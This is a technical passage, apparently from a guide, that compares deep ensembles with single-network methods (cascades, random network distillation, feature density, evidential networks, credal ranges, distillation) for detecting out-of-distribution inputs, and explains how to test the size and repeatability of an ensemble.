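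Xia and Bouganis measured the saving with two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, where the task was to reject predictions likely to be wrong. At an error rate of 5%, a single network could accept 54.2% of images, the pair 57.5% and the cascade 57.0%, so the cascade kept about 85% of the pair's gain over a single network. It used 4.91 billion multiplications per image, compared with 8.18 billion for the pair and 4.09 billion for one network. On an ordinary processor, the average wait was 51 milliseconds, compared with 84 for the pair.

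For out-of-distribution detection, the reduction in computation was smaller at first. The tests used pairs of EfficientNet and MobileNet networks, which are compact image models, on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar photographs. In one test, the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, and the window for passing images to the second network contained 15% of them. About half of all the images went on to the second network, so about 85% of the unfamiliar ones must have. Each image therefore needed about 1.5 network runs on average, 25% fewer than running both networks every time.

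The window was in the wrong place for this mixture because a threshold near the edge of the familiar images' scores tends to lie among the scores of unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis corrected this by setting the window from the scores of the mixed images, which requires no labels. If 20% of the mixture falls inside the window, the cascade runs an average of 1.2 networks per image, 40% fewer than running both on every image. In all the paper's detection tests, the adjusted cascades matched or beat larger single networks that used similar amounts of computation.

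The adjustment matters less when unfamiliar images are rare. If they make up 1% of the total and the original window still includes 15% of familiar images and 85% of unfamiliar ones, only about 16% of all images go on to the second network.

A cascade doesn't reduce training or storage, because every member must still be available. It can also increase the maximum latency. With one GPU per member, a full ensemble takes as long as a single prediction, but an input that continues through a cascade takes twice as long.

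A cascade also limits the choice of score, because disagreement can't be measured with only one member. Xia and Bouganis used Energy for detection, which works with a single network. If the members are each confident on the unfamiliar inputs but contradict one another, the first member will usually give a low novelty score and the cascade will stop before finding the contradiction. In that case, measuring disagreement across the full ensemble may be worth the extra computation.

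AUROC isn't suitable for evaluating a particular cascade either, because it counts all inputs, and most scores outside the window come from one network. If the alarm threshold is changed later, the window has to move with it, or the new decisions will depend mostly on the first member.

### One large network or several smaller ones?

If storage is limited, an engineer can also make each member smaller. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so four networks of half the width, or sixteen of a quarter the width, take about as much space as one of full width.

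In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020), Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed parameter budget among networks, using two image-network designs, VGG and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tuned the training settings separately for each width, since settings that suit a wide network may work less well for a narrow one. Over a wide range of budgets, including some smaller than one standard network, several medium-sized networks predicted better than one large network with the same total number of parameters. Splitting the budget among a fairly small number of networks was only moderately slower than using one wide network.

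They also estimated the best division without training every combination, by training six networks of each size, measuring ensembles of one to four, and extending the curves to larger ensembles. This usually identified the best division or the one next to it, and neighbouring divisions differed negligibly in quality.

The measure of quality was the negative log-likelihood on familiar images, after rescaling the predictions to correct for over- or underconfidence. It depends on the probability given to the correct class, so it can't be computed for an image that belongs to no class. The best division for prediction may therefore not be the best for detection. Narrower networks often disagree more, which could help detection, but Christensen and colleagues found that larger networks detected excluded classes better.

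Xia and Bouganis came closer to answering this in their detection tests, although they compared computation instead of storage. Making a single network larger didn't reliably reduce the share of unfamiliar images it accepted, and sometimes increased that share for EfficientNet on nature photographs. Adding a second network of the same size consistently reduced it. They tested only pairs, so their results don't show whether ten small networks would detect unfamiliar images better than two larger ones.

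## Can a single model replace the ensemble?

Shared layers and cascades reduce the computation an ensemble needs, but they still keep several members. Other methods take the novelty score from just one network. The most obvious replacement for the ensemble is a single larger network.

### One larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger network of similar accuracy lacks. They used five copies of each of ten image-network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, plus more than 200 networks that other researchers had trained.

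They started with disagreement, and measured the uncertainty of a prediction *p* as

$$U(p)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2 .$$

The uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction then splits into two parts, as entropy does:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)+V,$$

where *V* is the variance of each class probability across members, summed over classes. If disagreement carried its own warning, new kinds of image should cause more of it than familiar images that leave the individual members equally unsure. Abe and colleagues found almost no such difference. Disagreement was higher on the new images overall, but the gap nearly disappeared when they compared images with the same average member uncertainty. In their main examples it was about 1%. A few combinations, such as one DenseNet on very noisy images, showed a larger gap, but not consistently.

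This isn't true of every method that measures variance between models. One exception is a Gaussian process, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. On a toy problem with one input, its variance was much higher away from the training data, even at the same level of noise.

The researchers then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, a WideResNet. The two had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on CIFAR-10.1 (0.210), a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the WideResNet each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements were correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the wider network helped mostly on the same images as the ensemble.

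This bears on disagreement because of an exact identity. If *B* is the Brier score of a prediction on one image, then

$$B(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}B(p_m)-V .$$

The variance between members on an image is therefore the amount by which their averaged prediction improves on the average member's. If a wider network improves predictions on the same images by similar amounts, the variance also predicts where extra capacity would help.

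Part of the 0.81 correlation arises because the ensemble and the large network were both compared with the same ResNet-18. When that network happens to do badly on an image, both alternatives look better. Three unrelated networks with equally variable scores would produce a correlation of 0.5 this way. But the controls used the same baseline, and the researchers could not distinguish the correlation between the ensemble and the large network from that between two ensembles or two large networks. The shared baseline is therefore more of a problem for interpreting the size of the correlation than for comparing it with the controls.

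Ensembles weren't unusually robust to shifted data either. Across hundreds of models, performance on the original test images predicted performance on the shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. One exception was expected calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles did somewhat better than the trend.

The paper offers only indirect evidence that a larger network is enough for out-of-distribution detection. All its new images belonged to the original classes, so they were shifted data, and it reports no AUROC for detecting them. Xia and Bouganis provide more direct evidence. They found that adding a second network helped detection more consistently than using a larger one, though their finding covers only pairs of networks.

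Averaging over an ensemble also makes an image's score depend less on the starting weights. A larger network is still only one of many that training could have produced, so even if it matches the ensemble's average performance, retraining it might give a particular image a different score.

The comparison matched the models on performance but not on the resources they require. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve predictions.

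### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the ensemble's disagreement with one network's error on an artificial task:

1. Create a network with random weights and leave it untrained. This is the target.
2. Train a second network of the same design, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. This step needs no labels.
3. Run both networks on a new input and measure how far apart their outputs are.

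With *K* outputs, the score is the mean squared error

$$E(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2,$$

where $u_i$ is an output of the predictor and $g_i$ the matching output of the target. The error is close to zero on the training inputs. On an unfamiliar input, the predictor has had no training that would make it match the target.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, *E*/2 with *K* outputs has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of *K* + 1 separately trained networks. This holds even though the target's outputs are meaningless, which makes the score seem largely unrelated to the original task.

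The main step of the proof is short. At infinite width, training changes a network's output at *x* by a weighted sum of its initial errors on the training inputs, and the weights $w_n(x)$ are the same for every network of that design. If $f_0$ is a network before training and *f* the same network afterwards, its distance from the population mean μ is

$$f(x)-\mu(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_n w_n(x)\,f_0(x_n).$$

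The labels have cancelled out. The RND predictor follows the same rule, with the target's outputs as its labels. Writing $d_0$ for the difference between the untrained predictor and the target, the error after training is

$$u(x)-g(x)=d_0(x)-\sum_n w_n(x)\,d_0(x_n).$$

The right-hand sides have the same form. Because $d_0$ is the difference between two independent random networks, it has twice the variance of $f_0$. The average squared error is therefore 2σ² instead of σ², so the theorem uses half the error.

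An ensemble loses one degree of freedom by estimating its own mean, so it needs *K* + 1 networks to have *K* degrees of freedom. The RND error has a known mean of zero and the outputs are independent at infinite width, so *K* outputs provide *K* degrees of freedom.

With *K* = 100, one RND model is equivalent to 101 networks, and its score has a relative standard error of 14%. In the earlier example, one network takes 10 GPU-hours to train and 20 milliseconds to run on each input. Training 101 networks would take 1,010 GPU-hours, and running them on one GPU would take about two seconds per input. Training a classifier and an RND predictor of the same size would take about 20 GPU-hours, and running the classifier, predictor and target would take 60 milliseconds per input.

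Two RND models trained from different random weights will still give the same input different scores. In the infinite-width limit, these scores are as repeatable as those of a 101-member ensemble, but they separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones no better than disagreement among 101 networks would. If the networks in such an ensemble would agree on an unfamiliar input, the RND error will be low too.

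The researchers checked the theory with small two-layer networks. They trained 512 networks on ten points in three dimensions, trained one RND model with 512 outputs on the same points, and compared the ensemble's scores with the RND model's at 5,000 test points. As the networks got wider, the difference between the scores shrank sharply and their scales converged. The experiment had no separate out-of-distribution dataset, so it didn't measure detection.

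At ordinary widths, outputs that share hidden layers are usually correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the effective number of outputs is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho^2}.$$

With 100 outputs and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number is about 10, so the score would be only as steady as the variance across 11 networks. Adding outputs could not raise the effective number above 1/ρ², which is about 11.

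Feature learning can also make RND scores differ from ensemble scores. A classifier trained on labels may become insensitive to the background of a photograph, and an ensemble of such classifiers may then give similar predictions for a familiar object in a new setting. An RND predictor is trained without labels and has to reproduce whatever the random target does with the background, so the new setting could raise its error. This difference disappears at infinite width, because neither network learns new features.

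Zanger and colleagues also show how to change the target so that each output's error is a random sample from a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its prediction. Adding these errors to an estimate of the average prediction gives up to *K* plausible predictions from one RND model. This result also assumes infinite width.

### Distance from the training data

RND compares inputs with the training data indirectly. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) does so explicitly, using the features that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer. For each class, the engineer fits a Gaussian to the features of the training examples. A new input with features *e* then has density

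$$q(e)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(e;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples in class *k*, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of their features. The novelty score is −ln *q*(*e*), which is high where the training data are sparse.

Suppose a dataset has one feature and two equally common classes, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the best possible classifier for these classes with the feature density.

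| Feature value | Highest class probability | Density, relative to a class centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 0 (halfway between the classes) | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 6 (far beyond one class) | almost exactly 1 | 0.0003 |

The classifier is least confident on the input between the classes and most confident on the input at 6, far outside them. An ensemble of such classifiers would agree at 6, so neither disagreement nor total entropy would flag that input. The density at 6, however, is thousands of times lower than at a class centre.

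Kotelevskii and colleagues compared several methods of this kind with a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-100. DUQ measures the distance to a learned centre for each class, and SNGP replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process. Their own method, NUQ, can replace DDU's single Gaussian per class with a more flexible density estimate based on nearby training examples. NUQ's score rises when those examples are sparse or have mixed labels. The table gives the AUROC and its standard deviation over three training runs.

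| Method | Networks | SVHN | LSUN | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 5 | 0.829 ± 0.009 | 0.865 ± 0.008 | 0.837 ± 0.012 |
| DDU | 1 | 0.896 ± 0.016 | 0.921 ± 0.006 | 0.971 ± 0.031 |
| NUQ | 1 | 0.897 ± 0.016 | 0.923 ± 0.006 | 0.968 ± 0.038 |
| DUQ | 1 | 0.887 ± 0.063 | 0.908 ± 0.067 | 0.911 ± 0.084 |
| SNGP | 1 | 0.862 ± 0.074 | 0.837 ± 0.086 | 0.609 ± 0.125 |

DDU and NUQ beat the ensemble by about six points or more on every dataset. In the same group's tests of ensemble size, going from five members to ten never improved results by as much as one point, so changing the score helped far more than adding networks.

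The ensemble's AUROC varied less between runs in most cases, especially compared with DUQ and SNGP. Even with only three runs, five- or tenfold differences in this variation are probably real. An engineer who trains a single SNGP model could get a much better or worse detector than the average suggests.

On ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers mislabel with high confidence, an ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 0.519, compared with 0.741 for DDU and 0.824 for NUQ. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, the ensemble scored 0.844, DDU 0.801 and NUQ 0.995. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that ImageNet features are too complicated to model with one Gaussian per class. The density estimation method can therefore matter as much as the choice between one network and five.

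Estimating density also takes data, because the Gaussians fit poorly with few examples per class. With text classifiers trained on small fractions of two datasets, DDU was sometimes worse than the highest softmax probability at detecting unfamiliar text.

Feature collapse is a problem for feature distance too, because it makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar. The original version of DDU reduces this risk with spectral normalization and residual connections, which limit how closely a network can squeeze different inputs together. But the normalization must be applied during training, so it can't be added to a finished network.

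### Evidence and plausible ranges

Evidential networks try to learn from the training labels how well supported a prediction is. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence $z_k\ge 0$ for each class. The predicted probability is

$$p_k=\frac{z_k+1}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k+1),$$

and the novelty score is *K*/*S*. With ten classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of 0.1 and the score is 1. If the evidence adds up to 90, the score falls to 0.1.

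The numbers $z_k+1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. A 50–50 prediction can therefore rest on a lot of evidence, as with an ambiguous but familiar image, or on very little. An ensemble makes a similar distinction through how much its members disagree. But an evidential network learns from one label per image, and these labels contain no information about how the prediction would change if the network were retrained from scratch. Training on them also doesn't force the evidence to be low on inputs unlike the training data.

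The method in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* needs no new training run. It asks how far one class's raw output could shift, on every input at once, before the network fitted the training labels too badly. The engineer chooses a fraction α and allows any shift *t* that keeps the likelihood of the training labels at or above α times its original value. For an input with probability $p_k$, the shifted probability is

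$$\frac{p_k e^{t}}{1-p_k+p_k e^{t}} .$$

The largest and smallest allowed shifts give a range of plausible probabilities for each class. The novelty score is then the same entropy difference as in the credal wrapper.

If the allowed shifts run from −0.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes a range from 0.85 to 0.94, and a probability of 0.60 becomes a range from 0.48 to 0.71. The allowed shifts depend only on the training data, so two inputs with the same predicted probabilities get the same ranges and the same score. The method therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the network predicts the same probabilities for both.

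In one of the paper's medical examples, BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and its plausible ranges indicated little uncertainty.

The choice of α also matters a great deal. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.894 with α = 1, 0.885 with α = 0.95, 0.744 with α = 0.8, and 0.303 with α = 0.4, which is well below chance. In theory, α = 1 should leave no range for a perfectly fitted network, so every input should score zero. The good result presumably comes from small ranges that remain because the trained network isn't exactly at the best fit.

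### One network against twenty

The same paper tested all three single-network scores on the datasets it used for its ensembles of five, ten and twenty networks. It computed DDU and the plausible ranges from an ordinary trained ResNet-18, without spectral normalization for DDU. The evidential network needed its own training run.

| Method | Networks | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | FMNIST | ImageNet | Mean |
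|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 20 | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.890 | 0.926 |
| DDU | 1 | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.940 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| Plausible ranges, α = 1 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.844 | 0.885 |

DDU had a higher mean than the ensemble of twenty networks, leading by nearly eight points on ImageNet but trailing by six on FMNIST (clothing images). The evidential network came within one point of the five-member credal wrapper, which averaged 0.914.

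DDU's results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are odd, because both contain photographs of objects. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 were drawn from the same collection of tiny images, while ImageNet's were originally much larger. DDU's scores may therefore depend partly on how the images were produced. The twenty networks did slightly better on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation wouldn't account for DDU's poor results on the clothing images, which are greyscale and look nothing like CIFAR-10.

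Training one network took 36 minutes, while training ten for the credal wrapper, which had a mean AUROC of 0.922, took almost six hours. Computing the scores took 1.5 seconds with the plausible ranges and 11.4 seconds with ten networks. For the training time of one network, DDU was the best choice on average, but an engineer who expected inputs like CIFAR-100 or FMNIST would have done better with an ensemble.

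*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* argues that feature distance is not a substitute for an ensemble, even with a higher AUROC, because the two measure different things. A credal set describes uncertainty about the class probabilities, which affects the decision directly. DDU measures how familiar the input is, and it is less clear how someone should act on that.

For example, a classifier may correctly recognise a drawing of a dog from ImageNet-R, and all the ensemble members may agree. A familiarity score that separates ImageNet-R from the training distribution almost perfectly will still flag the drawing. Flagging it is useful for finding new kinds of data to label, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the classifier's answer.

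Plausible ranges can also show which answers are still possible. In one test, CLIP, a general image-and-text model, misclassified a ship that was out of the water in a dock. The ranges for ship, truck and automobile reached higher than the others, so a person checking the image would have had a short list of alternatives, which a distance from the training data wouldn't have provided.

### Teaching one network to imitate five

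In distillation, the engineer trains the ensemble as usual, then trains one new network, the student, to reproduce its predictions and replace it. Ordinary distillation copies only the members' average prediction, so the student can be used to estimate total entropy but not disagreement among the members.

Distribution distillation tries to keep both. The student outputs a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, and training makes the members' predictions likely under it. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class *k* and its variance are

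$$\bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad v_k=\frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

For an average of (0.6, 0.4), an $\alpha_0$ of 2 gives a variance of 0.08, which represents members that differ widely. An $\alpha_0$ of 200 gives 0.0012, which represents members that nearly agree. An evidential network produces the same kind of output but learns it from labels instead of from other networks.

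Fathullah and Gales could not use distribution distillation on their ordinary CIFAR-100 ensemble because its members were so confident on the training images that training the student became unstable. This difficulty is general because the student usually learns from the images the members were trained on, where the members disagree least.

The researchers got around this by distilling networks trained with their method, which adds random noise before the last layer. The table shows the AUROC of total entropy for the original five-member ensembles and their students.

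| Model | Time per image | Resized LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.3 ms | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Five ordinary networks | 11.5 ms | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Student of those five, copying the average | 2.3 ms | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| One network trained with noise | 2.3 ms | 0.807 | 0.860 |
| Five networks trained with noise | 11.5 ms | 0.848 | 0.899 |
| Student of those five, with a Dirichlet output | 2.3 ms | 0.832 | 0.884 |

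The student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction kept about 40% of the ensemble's gain on LSUN. On SVHN it scored two points worse than a single ordinary network, although that difference is within the variation between training runs. A student that matches five networks on familiar images may not behave like them on unfamiliar ones.

The Dirichlet student did better than five ordinary networks on both datasets and took a fifth of the time to make predictions. Much of this advantage came from training with noise, since one network trained that way gained four points on SVHN without a teacher.

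The Dirichlet student's disagreement score also had an AUROC of 0.864 on LSUN, compared with 0.835 for the five networks it learned from. A faithful copy wouldn't outperform the ensemble by three points, so the student's score is better understood as a new score that happened to work well on LSUN. A more elaborate student, which predicted a distribution over Dirichlet parameters, had a disagreement AUROC of only 0.745 on SVHN.

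Distillation takes more training time, because the student is trained in addition to the ensemble. With the earlier figures, training five members and a student of the same size takes 60 GPU-hours instead of 50, but each prediction takes 20 milliseconds instead of 100. After 450,000 inputs, the faster predictions have saved as much GPU time as the extra training used. A camera that records 25 frames a second reaches that number in five hours, while a hospital that scores 200 scans a day needs about six years.

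### Choosing by cost and access

The table shows the other methods under the same budget, assuming that the networks are the same size and all run on one GPU. It leaves out the small overhead of fitting densities or ranges.

| Method | Training (GPU-hours) | Prediction time | Storage | Works with an existing classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 50 | 100 ms | 500 MB | Yes, as one member |
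| Classifier with RND | 20 | 60 ms | 300 MB | Yes |
| Classifier with DDU | 10 | 20 ms | 100 MB | Yes, with access to its features |
| Evidential network | 10 | 20 ms | 100 MB | No |
| Classifier with plausible ranges | 10 | 20 ms | 100 MB | Yes, with access to its raw outputs |
| Student of five networks | 60 | 20 ms | 100 MB | No |

If a supplier provides only a model's raw outputs, the engineer can still compute plausible ranges from a set of labelled examples. If the engineer has access to the features and plenty of training data, DDU or NUQ is a better first choice, particularly for inputs to which the classifier wrongly assigns high confidence. RND can learn from unlabelled familiar inputs, which helps when data are plentiful but labels are expensive.

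DDU, RND and plausible ranges leave the classifier's answers unchanged, so they don't improve accuracy as an ensemble does. In Fathullah and Gales's CIFAR-100 experiment, a single network classified 74.6% of images correctly and an ensemble of five classified 79.3% correctly. The student trained to match the ensemble's average reached 77.9%, about 70% of the ensemble's gain, though it was no better than a single network at detecting house numbers.

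## How can the right number be found for a particular system?

An engineer who still wants an ensemble after comparing it with single-network methods has to choose its size, and published results are a poor guide. Two research groups' five-member ensembles differed by more than four AUROC points on the same pair of datasets. Testing different ensemble sizes on the system itself takes about ten training runs.

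The right measurement depends on what the score is for. Searching an image archive requires only a good ranking, a factory alarm needs a predictable number of false alarms, and a single medical scan should get nearly the same score after the ensemble is retrained. The measurement is best chosen before testing, because AUROC often levels off at an ensemble size where individual scores are still unstable.

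### Train a pool once and reuse it

The engineer trains ten networks in the same way and saves each one's predictions on unfamiliar inputs and on familiar inputs that were not in the training data. Any subset of the ten can then be used as an ensemble without further training. There are 45 possible ensembles of two, 120 of three and 252 of five. For each size, the engineer computes every ensemble's AUROC and plots the mean and standard deviation.

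*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports means and standard deviations over all 252 ensembles of five models. A pool of 30 contains 142,506 such ensembles, and Jordahn and colleagues used a random sample of them.

The unfamiliar inputs should range from obvious to subtle, with a separate curve for each kind. For a camera that sorts industrial parts, they could be random noise, photographs of other objects, parts from another factory, and a new part that differs from a known one by a single hole. When Saran and colleagues tested ensembles trained on human RNA, the mean AUROC was 0.79 on one coronavirus and 0.86 on three others, a difference larger than the range between their random seeds. If no unfamiliar inputs are available, the engineer can leave a known class out of training and test on that instead, but each excluded class needs its own pool.

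The number of test inputs also limits what the curves can show. With 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar inputs, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Averaging over more ensembles does not reduce this error.

The ensemble that scored best of the 252 is not necessarily the best one to deploy. The best of so many will look better than average even if all the networks are equally good, and much of its lead will probably disappear on new data.

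### Why the spread looks too small

Ensembles from the same pool share members. For a quantity that averages over members, this makes the standard deviation between ensembles of size *M* from a pool of *P* networks too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{M}{P}} .$$

| Ensemble size | Ensembles in a pool of ten | Members that two of them share, on average | Spread, as a share of its true value |
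|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.9 | 84% |
| 5 | 252 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 7 | 120 | 4.9 | 55% |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 1 | – | 0% |

The spread therefore falls to zero at ten members, even if ten is far too few. Dividing the spread by the factor corrects most of this. If the AUROC of the 252 five-member ensembles has a standard deviation of 0.006, the standard deviation for separately trained ensembles would be about 0.0085. The correction is approximate because AUROC is not a simple average over members, and any spread estimated from only ten networks is rough.

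Error bars on the mean can be much further off. Jordahn and colleagues report means with a range of two standard errors. Treating 30 ensembles of 20 networks as separate trials makes the standard error of an averaged quantity nearly eight times too small, because all the ensembles are drawn from the same 30 networks. Drawing more ensembles adds almost no information about how other networks would have behaved.

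Resampling with replacement gives a spread of AUROC values even at the full size of the pool. The engineer draws ten networks from the ten with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, computes the AUROC, and repeats this a few hundred times. *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (Lopes, 2019) develops this kind of resampling for the error rate of random forests and similar classifiers, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Convergence of Randomized Ensembles* (2019) does the same for regression. Both methods are used to judge whether an ensemble is large enough to perform almost as well as an infinite one.

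Lopes's guarantee holds as the number of members grows without limit. That assumption is reasonable for decision trees, which train quickly, but with ten neural networks the result is only a rough guide. Resampling also lowers disagreement, because it can pick the same network more than once and copies never disagree. The spread across resamples is useful, but the mean should come from the original ensembles.

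### Would a second ensemble give the same scores?

To measure repeatability, the engineer splits the ten networks into two groups of five, scores every input with both groups, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. The engineer can average this correlation over the 126 possible splits. Comparing smaller ensembles with the whole pool, which contains them, would overstate the agreement.

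The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts the correlation for larger ensembles. If $r_M$ is the correlation between two separate ensembles of *M* members, ensembles *k* times as large have a correlation of

$$r_{kM}=\frac{k\,r_M}{1+(k-1)\,r_M}.$$

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the formula to measurements from networks trained with different random seeds. If τ² is the variance between inputs' true scores and *e*²/*M* is the noise variance left after averaging *M* members, then

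$$r_M=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2/M}.$$

A correlation of 0.80 between five-member ensembles means the noise variance is a quarter of τ². With ten members, the noise variance falls to an eighth of τ² and the correlation rises to 0.89. With twenty, it falls to a sixteenth and the correlation rises to 0.94. Reaching 0.95 would take 24 members, and reaching 0.99 would take 124.

The formula is exact for scores that average over comparable members, such as average member entropy or average Energy, and approximate for scores that measure disagreement. If the score is a variance and the outputs are Gaussian, the noise variance is inversely proportional to *M* − 1, so going from five members to ten gives *k* = 9/4 instead of 2. The predictions barely change, to 0.90 for ten members and 0.95 for twenty. Mutual information is harder to predict because small ensembles understate it by different amounts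 on different inputs.

Smaller ensembles from the same pool can be used to check the prediction. If five-member ensembles correlate at 0.80, separate pairs should correlate at about 0.62 and separate trios at about 0.71. If the measured values are far from these, the extrapolation to twenty members is probably wrong too.

Li and Ni also show how much the choice of score matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with eight seeds and computed two measures of how difficult each training image was: the size of the prediction error early in training, and how much the probability of the correct class fluctuated during training. The estimated correlation between single runs was 0.58 for the first measure and 0.84 for the second. By the formula, averaging about four runs of the first measure would make it as repeatable as one run of the second. These measures are not novelty scores, but an engineer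 can compare total entropy and disagreement in the same way.

A high correlation can also come from an easy set of inputs. In the example above, if the true scores within one group of inputs had half the standard deviation and the same noise, the correlation within that group would be 0.50 instead of 0.80. Li and Ni saw something like this within single classes of about 500 images, where some estimates from two runs were close to zero or slightly negative. Part of that is probably the error of estimating from only two runs. It still makes sense to calculate the correlation separately for familiar inputs and for each kind of unfamiliar input, because including random-noise inputs can make almost any score look repeatable.

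### Count the alarms that change

Correlation does not change if one ensemble scores every input higher than the other, but a fixed threshold then produces more alarms. For a system with an alarm, the engineer should therefore also count decisions:

1. Set each five-member ensemble's threshold so that it flags 5% of one set of familiar inputs.
2. Apply both ensembles to new familiar inputs and to each kind of unfamiliar input.
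3. Count the inputs that one ensemble flags and the other does not.

Researchers call the equivalent count for class predictions churn. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, point out that two models can have the same accuracy but different boundaries between the classes. They propose a measure that compares the distribution of one network's outputs over a test set with the average distribution from many networks. It is the share of test inputs that one would have to discount for the two distributions to match, and they use it to suggest how many training runs an ensemble needs. For alarms, counting input by input is still necessary, because two networks can have the same overall distribution of outputs and give a particular input very different scores.

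The overall share of matching decisions can overstate how well two ensembles agree. Two detectors that each flag 5% of inputs at random still agree on 90.5% of inputs. The share of one ensemble's alarms that the other also raises is more informative. The table shows both shares for familiar inputs, assuming Gaussian scores with the correlations from the earlier example.

| Members | Correlation | Matching decisions | Alarms that the second ensemble repeats |
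|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 96% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 97% | 72% |

A correlation of 0.80, which many people would consider good, means that half of the false alarms depend on which networks the engineer happened to train. The engineer can repeat the count on unfamiliar inputs to find how many of the correct alarms also depend on this.

For a single input, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, give a formula for the chance that the decision changes. If the score is *s*, the threshold is *t* and the score's standard deviation is *T*, the chance is about

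$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{T}\right).$$

For an averaged score, *T* is the standard deviation between members divided by √*M*. The present ensemble is itself a random sample, so its score may not be the centre of the possible scores, as the formula assumes. The difference between two ensembles' scores has a standard deviation of √2 *T*, and using this in place of *T* gives a more cautious estimate. For example, if the score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.25 and the standard deviation between members is 0.10, the chance that a second ensemble decides differently is about 21% with five members and 6% with twenty.

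A stable decision can still be wrong, as Lee and Kang note.

If the test used groups of five but the final system uses all ten networks, the engineer must set the threshold again with all ten. The engineer should set it on familiar inputs that were not used for training, because members usually agree more on the training data than they will in use. With 1,000 such inputs, the true false-alarm rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5%. The engineer can narrow that range by adding familiar inputs, but not by adding members.

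### Compare one network at the same cost

Before training more members, the engineer should check whether another score does better with the networks already in the pool. Each of the ten can serve as a single-network detector, using Energy or the density of its features. This gives ten AUROCs for each score without training any more classifiers.

A fair comparison also uses the same number of networks for both scores. With five networks, the engineer can average their feature-density scores and compare the result with the disagreement among the same five. Densities from different networks are on different scales, so it is better to convert each score to a percentile among familiar inputs before averaging.

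The results on coronavirus RNA show why this step is worthwhile. Saran and colleagues compared their ten-member ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which had a mean AUROC of 0.89, against 0.84 for the ensembles. At a 5% false-alarm rate, dropout detected 40% of the viral sequences and the ensembles detected 26%. Dropout used a tenth as many trained networks but ran its network 100 times on each input, so it would not save computation if prediction time were the main limit. Its advantage may not carry over to other data. In cell-type identification, dropout gave high uncertainty for almost every cell even though it classified about 99% of them correctly.

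Single-network scores need the same repeatability test. Lee and Kang studied detectors that compare an input's features with a set of reference examples. They kept the network fixed and redrew the reference examples 200 times. For a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, the standard deviation was close to

$$\frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of reference examples in the nearest class and $\sigma_u$ is how much that class varies in the direction of the new input. In one set of skin-lesion images, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference examples. With equal variation, the score for an input near the rarest class would be almost eight times as noisy as for one near the most common class.

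This experiment left out the variation that comes from retraining the network. For a complete comparison, the engineer would retrain the network and redraw the reference examples together, then count changed alarms in the same way as for the ensembles.

### When to stop adding members

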